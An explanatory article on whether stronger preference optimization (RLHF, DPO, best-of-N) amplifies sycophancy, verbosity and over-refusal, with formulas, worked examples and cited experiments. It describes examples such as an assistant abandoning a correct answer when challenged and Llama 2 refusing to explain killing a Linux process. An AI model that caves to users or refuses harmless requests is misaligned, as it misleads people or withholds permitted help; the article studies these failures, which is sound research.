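# Do larger preference-optimization updates also increase sycophancy, verbosity and over-refusal?

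## What does preference optimization change in a model, and how is the size of the change measured?

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which the model learns to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The preferences come from people or from other models standing in for them. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). This stage makes chat assistants noticeably better to use, but it also has a reputation for making them agree with the user too readily (sycophancy), write too much (verbosity) or turn down harmless requests (over-refusal).

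The hypothesis that more preference optimization makes any resulting side effects worse is vague. A developer can do "more" preference optimization in at least five ways, and different measures of how much the model has changed can give conflicting results. Sycophancy also covers several behaviours, and sometimes one increases while another decreases in the same model.

### From base model to preference-trained model

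Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Because a base model continues text, it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example prompts with good answers. The resulting SFT checkpoint behaves like an assistant and is the starting point for preference optimization.

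*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, set the pattern for later pipelines. It used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, then human rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. Recent pipelines are much larger and rely less on people. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model family, lists about 2.15 million SFT prompts and 260,000 preference pairs for its instruction-following model. That model is then trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics, so the released version differs from the preference-trained one.

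Preference optimization can change both how a model formats its answers and how well it performs on benchmarks. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, compares models before and after DPO on 16 shared prompts. The SFT answers tend to be a single block of prose, while the DPO answers keep the same facts but put the definition first and add headers and numbered lists. In development runs for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the best preference data raised the average benchmark score from 51.9 to 60.4 and the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 65.5 to 80.0. Unwanted effects have to be weighed against these intended ones.

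### Preference pairs, reward models and the two formulas

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Human labelers ranked the answers used to train InstructGPT. For about half of Olmo 3's pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model without ranking the answers, assuming the large model's was better.

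RLHF uses the pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so the reward scale has no natural zero.

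The language model then trains to earn high reward without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and answers that the model itself writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT checkpoint. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the language model can drift toward bad answers that score well, because a reward model is reliable only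 on answers similar to those it learned from.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the ideal model takes each answer's reference probability, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. (The inverse $b = 1/\lambda$ is the tilt strength, since it sets how steeply the model leans towards high reward.) Turned around, the solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, which leaves a loss containing nothing but the two models and the pairs:

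$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The quantity $g$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss depends only on the difference in $g$ between the chosen and rejected answers, and it falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, as long as $g$ drops faster for the rejected one.

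Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta$ for both the RLHF and DPO coefficients because the two coincide in their derivation, but it is safer to treat them separately. RLHF has an explicit KL penalty, computed on the model's own answers. The DPO loss has no such penalty, so only $\beta$ and the preference pairs limit how far the model moves from the reference. The standard interpretation is that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, but in practice it can also leave the model farther away.

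DPO also uses less memory than classic RLHF, holding two models at once instead of four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

### Sycophancy, verbosity and over-refusal

Sycophancy means siding with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give a typical case in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. An assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubts the answer and asks whether it is sure, the assistant apologizes and switches to India.

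One standard measure of sycophancy is how often a model changes a correct answer when challenged. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly. It follows each answer with one of 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake, and averages the resulting rates. Another measure is how often a model agrees with a user who describes a background and some beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. There is usually no right answer, so 50% agreement counts as neutral. A third approach scores open-ended advice for what researchers call social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

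These measures are not interchangeable. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied all three to successive checkpoints of three open models. In one of them, Tülu 3 8B, the preference stage lowered the flip rate from 50.9% to 45.1% but raised opinion agreement from 84.8% to 92.0%, so the model became less sycophantic by the first measure and more sycophantic by the second.

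The wording of the test also has a large effect on the flip rate. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, the flip benchmark that Yang and colleagues adapted. Naming a specific answer in the user's objection raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. In a separate multiple-choice test, moving a formatting instruction from the objection into the question raised caving by 19.0 points in one model and lowered it by 7.8 in another. Comparing flip rates from studies that word their tests differently is therefore not very informative. Using a fixed template helps, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison between models, because the same edit moved these two models in opposite directions.

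Verbosity is extra length that does not improve the answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a verbose assistant names Canberra and adds three paragraphs on how the city was founded. Counting tokens is the obvious way to measure verbosity, but it is crude because longer answers do better on some tasks. When the Olmo 3 developers limited length during preference training, math benchmark scores fell, although their own informal testers almost uniformly preferred the shorter model.

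Length-controlled win rates try to separate answer quality from length. A judge model compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a statistical correction estimates how often the model's answers would win if length gave no advantage. Lambert notes that two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added such corrections after long answers had inflated models' scores. A rising token count is good evidence of verbosity when the length-controlled win rate stays flat, but not on its own.

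Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. In a well-known example, a user asked Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The model declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts worded like dangerous ones that a model refuses, and XSTest is a common benchmark for this. They also need to measure the refusal rate on harmful prompts, because a model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the harmless set.

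### Ways to make the update larger

The most direct way to make the update larger is to train on more pairs or for more steps. Raising the learning rate, which scales every step, has a similar effect. The Olmo 3 developers swept both, treating them as joint controls on the total amount of optimization. Developers normally run preference optimization gently. *WildTrace* (2026), for example, describes a DPO run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with one pass through the data, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 5$. The learning rate in the SFT stage was 80 times as high.

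In theory, adjusting $\beta$ or the KL penalty controls the size of the change, but their values do not carry over between methods. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes one pipeline that uses $\beta = 5$ in its DPO stage and a KL coefficient of 0.01 in its reinforcement learning. That DPO variant divides each log-probability by the answer's length, so for a 500-token answer, $\beta = 5$ puts the same weight on each token as $\beta = 0.01$ would in the ordinary loss. Some pipelines, such as Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty to adjust in reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers saw no over-optimization or instability from dropping it.

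Best-of-N sampling does not change the model's weights. The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest reward. This makes any given answer at most N times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed $\log N$, or about 2.8 for N = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Lambert, summarizing earlier experiments on over-optimized reward models, puts its KL divergence at roughly ten times that of best-of-N for curves of the same shape.

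Finally, one can extrapolate the weights. If $\theta_0$ is the weights of the SFT checkpoint and $\theta_1$ is the weights of the preference-trained model, their difference is $\Delta\theta = \theta_1 - \theta_0$. The extrapolated model has weights $\theta_1 + \alpha\Delta\theta$, where the extrapolation factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the difference is added again.

### Three measures of size that need not agree

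KL divergence measures how much the trained model's behaviour differs from the reference model's. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The result depends on the prompts and on whether it is reported per answer or per token. For example, 0.5 per token is 50 over a 100-token answer.

The preference margin is the gap inside the DPO loss before $\beta$ multiplies it:

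$$m = g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l).$$

It starts at zero and grows as the model separates chosen from rejected answers.

The norm of the weight difference, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. Computing it requires no prompts or answers.

KL divergence and the margin can change by different amounts because they are measured on different text. KL is measured on answers that the trained model writes, while the margin is measured on fixed answers in a dataset, many of which other models wrote. Suppose training cuts the probability of one rejected answer from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-40}$. The margin on that pair grows by 23, but the KL divergence hardly changes because the model would almost never have written that answer anyway.

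The norm of the weight change is a less direct measure of behaviour change than KL divergence. A network's answers are far more sensitive to changes in some combinations of weights than in others, so two updates with the same norm can have very different effects. Best-of-N sampling even produces a positive KL divergence without changing any weights.

The three measures grow at different rates, even along a straight line in weight space. Doubling a small step away from the SFT checkpoint doubles the weight norm and roughly doubles the margin, but it roughly quadruples the KL divergence, because KL is at its minimum of zero at the checkpoint and rises quadratically from there. A side effect that appears proportional to the weight norm would therefore appear to grow with the square root of KL. Saying that a side effect "grows in proportion to the update" is ambiguous without naming the measure.

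The training loss can't substitute for any of these measures. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) points out that the loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the margin $m$, so a margin of 100 at $\beta = 0.01$ gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at $\beta = 0.02$. Two runs at these values of $\beta$, with learning rates chosen to offset the difference, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3. They also ended about 14 percentage points apart in length-controlled win rate. On another dataset, the same setup produced KL divergences that differed by a factor of about 10.

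### What would show that a side effect scales

Testing whether a trait increases with the size of the update requires training the same starting model on the same preference dataset at several update sizes, and measuring both the wanted and unwanted traits at each size.

Most of the available evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, which have only two data points each. In Yang and colleagues' careful study of three models on three benchmarks, sycophancy rose at the preference stage in four of nine cases. This is evidence about whether these stages, as their developers ran them, added sycophancy, but it doesn't show what an update half or twice as large would have done. Some of the comparisons also had little room to show an increase. SmolLM3, for example, already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time before its preference stage, and the rate was the same afterward.

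Two points are probably too few to describe these curves, because there is good reason to think they are not straight. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic-puzzle benchmark rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then levelled off or fell, while a mathematics score was still rising. The same training would have looked helpful, useless or harmful for a given skill, depending on when it stopped.

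Small and large updates have to be compared on the same dataset, because the dataset can determine the direction of the effect. Otherwise, the comparison would mostly measure differences between the datasets. Blank and colleagues started with an SFT checkpoint that had a flip rate of about 12%. They trained it on pairs whose chosen answers came from a large model and whose rejected answers came from a small one. This raised the flip rate to 35%, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

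Measuring wanted and unwanted traits together shows whether a developer faces a trade-off. If flips and answer quality rise together, the developer can choose how many flips to accept for better answers. If quality peaks while flips keep rising, training past the peak adds flips without improving answers. A developer can't distinguish these cases by measuring flips alone.

Blank and colleagues come close to this design in another experiment. They trained on random subsets of increasing size from one dataset and tracked both the flip rate and the share of preference pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability. The two rose along similar curves. However, they tested only one kind of sycophancy and measured the size of the update by the number of examples, without reporting KL divergence. They also measured the wanted change only by the model's fit to the preference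 pairs, which may keep improving after the answers have stopped getting better.

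## Why would stronger optimization amplify an unwanted trait?

Preference optimization makes high-reward answers more likely, so it should also amplify any trait that those answers tend to have. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in an idealized version of RLHF. They studied models that agree with a user's false claim, but their main formula applies to any measurable trait of an answer. On a given prompt, the trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with reward among the answers the model already gives, and less common if the correlation is negative.

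The paper writes the tilt strength as β. It appears below as $b$, because β already stands for the coefficient in the DPO loss.

### How reward reweights a model's answers

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the model before preference optimization, which also serves as the reference model. If the KL penalty has the coefficient $1/b$, one can rearrange the RLHF objective for any candidate model $\pi$ on a prompt $x$ into

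$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\frac{1}{b}\log Z_b-\frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_b(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,r(x,y)}}{Z_b(x)},\qquad Z_b(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e^{b\,r(x,y)}\big].$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best model is therefore $\pi_b$, the same solution that DPO is built on. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a similar short proof.

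If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at $b=1$ and 7.4 at $b=2$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $b$, so $b$ is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the rewards.

Now let $g(x,y)$ be the trait. It could be 1 for an answer that agrees with a false claim and 0 for one that corrects it, or it could be the number of tokens. Its average under the new model is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g\,e^{br}]/Z_b$. Subtracting its average under the base model gives

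$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{br}\big)}{Z_b}.$$

$Z_b$ is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. The covariance is computed over the base model's answers to a single prompt, so correlations across prompts don't affect it. For example, if hard questions tend to get both long answers and high rewards, that alone doesn't make the model write more.

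When $b$ is small, $e^{br}$ is close to $1+br$ and the change is about $b\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)$. For a yes-or-no trait that the base model shows with probability $p$, this becomes

$$\text{change}\approx b\;p(1-p)\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward tilt, the average reward of answers with the trait minus that of answers without it. Under weak optimization, then, the sign of the change depends only on the sign of the tilt. (A similar first-order argument applies to small steps in the weights.)

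### A worked example

For a yes-or-no trait, there is also an exact formula that is easy to compute. Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{br}$ over the base model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over its correcting answers.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. The odds of agreeing start at 3 to 7, or 0.43, and are multiplied by $e^{0.5b}$. At $b=1$ they rise to 0.71, which is an agreement rate of 41%. A reward gap of 0.5 is moderate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

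The table gives results for larger $b$, for prompts with the opposite tilt, and for a mixture in which 35% of prompts tilt towards agreement and 65% against it.

| Agreement rate | $b=0$ | $b=1$ | $b=2$ | $b=4$ | Limit for large $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that tilt towards agreement | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 100% |
| Prompts that tilt against agreement | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
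| Average over the mixture | 30% | 28% | 28% | 30% | 35% |

The average hardly changes between $b=0$ and $b=4$, although agreement more than doubles on about a third of the prompts. A developer who tracked only the average would conclude that optimization had no effect on sycophancy. The same problem affects any benchmark that reports a single rate before and after training.

On the prompts that tilt towards agreement, the KL divergence is about 0.03, 0.12 and 0.45 at the three values of $b$. It again grows roughly with the square of the step, while agreement rises roughly in proportion to the step.

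### Why the effect can level off or reverse

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never agrees. With the same tilt of 0.5 at $b=1$, a model that agrees half the time moves to 62%, while one that agrees 2% of the time moves only to 3.3%. A rate of 98% can rise by at most 2 points. Stronger optimization eventually raises the 2% rate as well (to 13% at $b=4$), but it can't raise a rate of zero, because reweighting can't produce an answer the base model never gives.

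A reversal can happen because $e^{br}$ grows so quickly with reward that a few very high-scoring answers dominate the average. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, most correcting answers earn 0, and a rare correcting answer earns much more. If the rare answer makes up 1% of the correcting ones and earns 4, the tilt is 0.96 in favour of agreement, and agreement rises from 30% to 43% at $b=1$. At $b=2$ it falls to 9%, because the rare corrections now outweigh everything else.

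Swapping the two groups makes agreement fall from 30% to 19% at $b=1$ and then jump to 64% at $b=2$. This case is more worrying because an audit of average rewards would show a tilt against agreement, and a lightly optimized model would seem to confirm it. The sign of the tilt reliably predicts whether agreement rises or falls only near the base model, and how near depends on the upper tails of the two reward distributions.

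### Where a reward tilt comes from

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, so its tilt should reflect how raters judge an agreeing answer against a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, can't create a gap between the groups. Shapira and colleagues show that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, the tilt equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one.

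Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose 80% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the other 20%, perhaps those that endorse something absurd, win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of all comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.1 lower than that of corrections, because rare, lopsided losses count heavily in log-odds. If the raters' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the learned tilt, as in one constructed case in the paper where the log-odds are +0.32 and the tilt is −0.07.

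Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Raters may favour such answers because they find them kinder or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared beliefs matter, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when someone else does, but they did not test this.

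### How often real reward models tilt towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 correcting answers with an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

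The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. The experiment didn't control for tone or length, which the two instructions may also have changed, so part of the gap could come from the reward models scoring an encouraging style higher. The theory also concerns answers a model gives without such instructions, and these may be less clear-cut.

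Newer reward models have the same problem to varying degrees. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement on 24% to 63% of these questions. The highest figure came from the one older model, but a newer one reached 58%. These figures don't measure how strongly the models favoured agreement.

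### Best-of-N as a measure of optimization strength

Raising N in best-of-N sampling is a cheap substitute for training a model at many values of $b$. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence from the base model is exactly

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.19 for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 16 and 2.5 for N = 32. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) establishes that this expression is an upper bound in general.

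Shapira and colleagues also derive a covariance formula for best-of-N. The change in the agreement rate is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,\,U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that a given answer matches or beats on reward. Because $U$ is a rank, the margin by which an answer wins doesn't matter, so best-of-N and exponential reweighting can amplify agreement by different amounts. However, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, applied both methods to the same pools of 8,192 answers per prompt and found that the best achievable quality depended on the amount of preference data in almost the same way.

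To test their prediction, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of the measured tilt and ran best-of-N on a separate SFT model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts that tilted towards agreement, and less often on the rest. This result follows partly from the design, because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and pick the answers. But the test also provides evidence that a tilt measured on answers one model was asked to write in a particular way applies to another model's ordinary answers. It also suggests that the average gap was enough to predict the direction of the change at these values of N, and that the tails did not reverse it.

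A version of the SFT model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT model over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the trained version was an existing public checkpoint and the reward used to train it may have had different tilts from those measured. The theory would also have allowed average sycophancy to fall, since most prompts tilted against agreement.

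### The same formula for length and refusal

For length, $g$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and its growth depends on its covariance with reward. Suppose the answers to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.1. The average answer is then about 10 tokens longer at $b=1$. If length and reward follow a joint normal distribution, it grows by another 10 tokens with each further unit of $b$. Length therefore need not level off as an agreement rate does, at least until answers are as long as any the base model would produce.

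Whether stronger optimization makes responses longer or shorter depends on the reward model. In a test by Fein and colleagues on school mathematics problems, the older reward model favoured wordy correct solutions, while several newer ones penalized them, sometimes scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Across the five models, the correlation between length and reward within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value, but $b$ multiplies it.

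Refusal works like agreement, except that the reward should favour refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Over-refusal would grow if a reward model scored refusals above answers on harmless requests that look dangerous. It should grow fastest on borderline requests, which the base model refuses only some of the time, and more slowly on plainly innocent ones.

Some evidence suggests that reward models favour refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that could come from a well-meaning or a malicious user, then scored several kinds of reply with six reward models. The models often favoured refusals, with or without an explanation, and undervalued replies that gave general information without actionable detail. In a study with 480 participants, these partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.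 Because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, the scores don't establish that reward models favour refusing clearly harmless prompts.

A developer can also deliberately design the reward to favor or discourage a trait. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages two scores, one from an ordinary reward model and one from a judge model that encourages the trained model not to refuse.

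### Removing the tilt from the reward

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on prompts that contain a false claim. Shapira and colleagues asked for the model closest in KL divergence to the fully optimized one, on the condition that it agrees no more often than the base model did. The penalty that produces it is

$$c(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{1}{b}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

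In the worked example, $c$ is 0.5 at every $b$ on the prompts that tilt towards agreement, which exactly cancels the tilt. On the other prompts $c$ is zero, so optimization can keep reducing agreement there. The correction stops agreement from rising above 30% but does not lower the initial 30%.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false claims. This penalty only keeps average agreement from rising, so it has a serious weakness: it can miss increases on some of the prompts. In the mixture above, average agreement falls to 28% at $b=1$ and $b=2$, so the penalty is zero even as agreement climbs to 54% on a third of the prompts.

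Either version needs to detect during training whether an answer agrees with the user, and to determine whether the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that favour the user's view. Optimizing against an imperfect detector also rewards answers that exploit its errors.

Shapira and colleagues did not try the correction in practice, but an earlier experiment tested a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to score sycophancy inside a reward model. They subtracted this score from the reward and ran best-of-N with N up to 32 on requests for feedback about 300 poems. Increasing N made the feedback depend more on whether the user had said they liked the poem when the plain reward was used, but less when the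 corrected reward was used.

Agreement on factual questions may be harder to isolate than flattery about poems. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a linear "agreement" direction from their reward models, but whenever this reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. Reducing only the unwanted agreement requires distinguishing users who are mistaken from users who are right.

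### What the idealized model leaves out

The theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum $\pi_b$, which treats each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to agree on some prompts may make it more agreeable on others. The 35% and 65% groups in the example could therefore influence each other, which the formula doesn't capture. This may also help explain the finding that sycophancy can rise after training on preference data with no visible agreement bias.

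The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. With limited data, the learned reward is only partly related to what raters want. Aouad and colleagues proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. They also proved that the gain has a ceiling, which rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters, the peak gain followed this pattern closely.

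That ceiling applies only to true reward. How much a trait changes depends on its covariance with the learned reward, including that reward's errors, and the trait can keep changing after the useful information in the comparisons has run out. Optimization past that point could make answers longer or more agreeable without making them better.

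## Do β and the KL penalty control how far the model moves?

In the idealized theory, the tilt strength determines exactly how far a model moves. In practice, developers can't set that distance directly. They choose β in DPO or the KL penalty coefficient in RLHF, but the distance also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training.

In the textbook derivation of DPO, which assumes perfect optimization, a smaller β lets the model end up farther from the reference. Kruzhilov studied the training process and found that β also multiplies the gradient, so a run with a very small β may hardly leave the reference at all.

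### β sets both the strength of the push and the point where it fades

For a single preference pair with margin $m$, the slope of the DPO loss has the size

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial m}\right| = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The factor β in front scales the push towards a larger margin. The second factor starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, and it shrinks sooner when β is large. At $m=0$ the slope is 0.05 for β = 0.1, ten times the slope of 0.005 for β = 0.01. At $m=100$ the slope for β = 0.1 is about 600 times smaller than the slope for β = 0.01.

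Suppose learning effectively stops once the slope falls to some small value τ, which stands in for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta/(1+e^{\beta m})=\tau$ and solving for $m$ gives the stopping margin:

$$m^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau.$$

If β is 2τ or less, the slope starts at or below τ, so the formula predicts no movement. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises with β until about β = 4.6τ and then falls.

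Kruzhilov compared this formula with DPO runs at 14 values of β. The runs trained Qwen3-4B, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, on human preferences from HelpSteer3. They all used the same learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. The table uses τ = 0.0006.

| β | Stopping margin from the formula | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
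|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 51 | no run | no run |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

Cutting β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the KL divergence from 0.54 to 0.83 per token, as expected from the textbook account. Cutting it further, to 0.0005, lowered the divergence to 0.04, below the 0.07 measured at β = 0.075.

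The formula correctly predicts the shape of the curve but not its values. It gives an upper limit for a single pair, and the measured averages are between a quarter and a half of that limit. The run at β = 0.001 also moved a good deal, although the formula predicts no movement. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the location of the peak in this same sweep, so the match between the predicted and measured peaks is not independent evidence for the formula. The measured KL values rise and then fall as β increases, and that result doesn't depend on the formula.

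### How the optimizer changes the picture

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size. Halving β halves both the gradient and that estimate, so the step stays about the same. This fails only when gradients are so small that the tiny constant AdamW adds to the estimate dominates it. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happens around β = 10⁻⁵ in one model and 10⁻⁶ in another, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by AI, models trained at β = 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference model, while one trained at β = 0.001 clearly learned.

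With the front factor cancelled, β affects only how the push fades, so halving β doubles the stopping margin. The textbook reading should therefore hold for AdamW at ordinary values of β, provided training lasts long enough for the push to fade. In a short run, $\beta m$ may stay close to zero at every β tested. All the runs then receive nearly the same push, and β makes little difference to how far the model moves.

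As a fix, Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, which has much the same effect under SGD. This stops β from scaling the training steps without changing the ideal model.

### Why equal losses can hide different distances

Kruzhilov's runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 reached nearly the same validation loss at very different KL divergences, because the loss depends only on $\beta m$, the product of β and the margin. Both runs used SGD on UltraFeedback, and the β = 0.01 run had twice the learning rate. The β = 0.02 run had the lower loss at first, because the same margin gave it a larger $\beta m$. Its gradient then shrank and the other run caught up, until both had about the same $\beta m$ and loss. By then the β = 0.01 run had a much larger margin.

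The model that had moved farther had a lower length-controlled win rate, 48.6% against 62.4%. A developer choosing between them by validation loss would have had no reason to prefer the one with the higher win rate.

The losses don't always match this closely. On HH-RLHF, a noisier preference dataset, a similar pair of runs had visibly different losses for much of training, and their KL divergences differed by a factor of 2 to 3.

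### Researchers disagree about which direction is stronger

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, follow the textbook convention that β is the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, use the opposite convention, in which a larger β gives stronger updates. Their method gives each preference pair its own β between 0.03 and 0.3, and assigns the highest values to pairs that annotator models rate as having a large and certain difference in quality.

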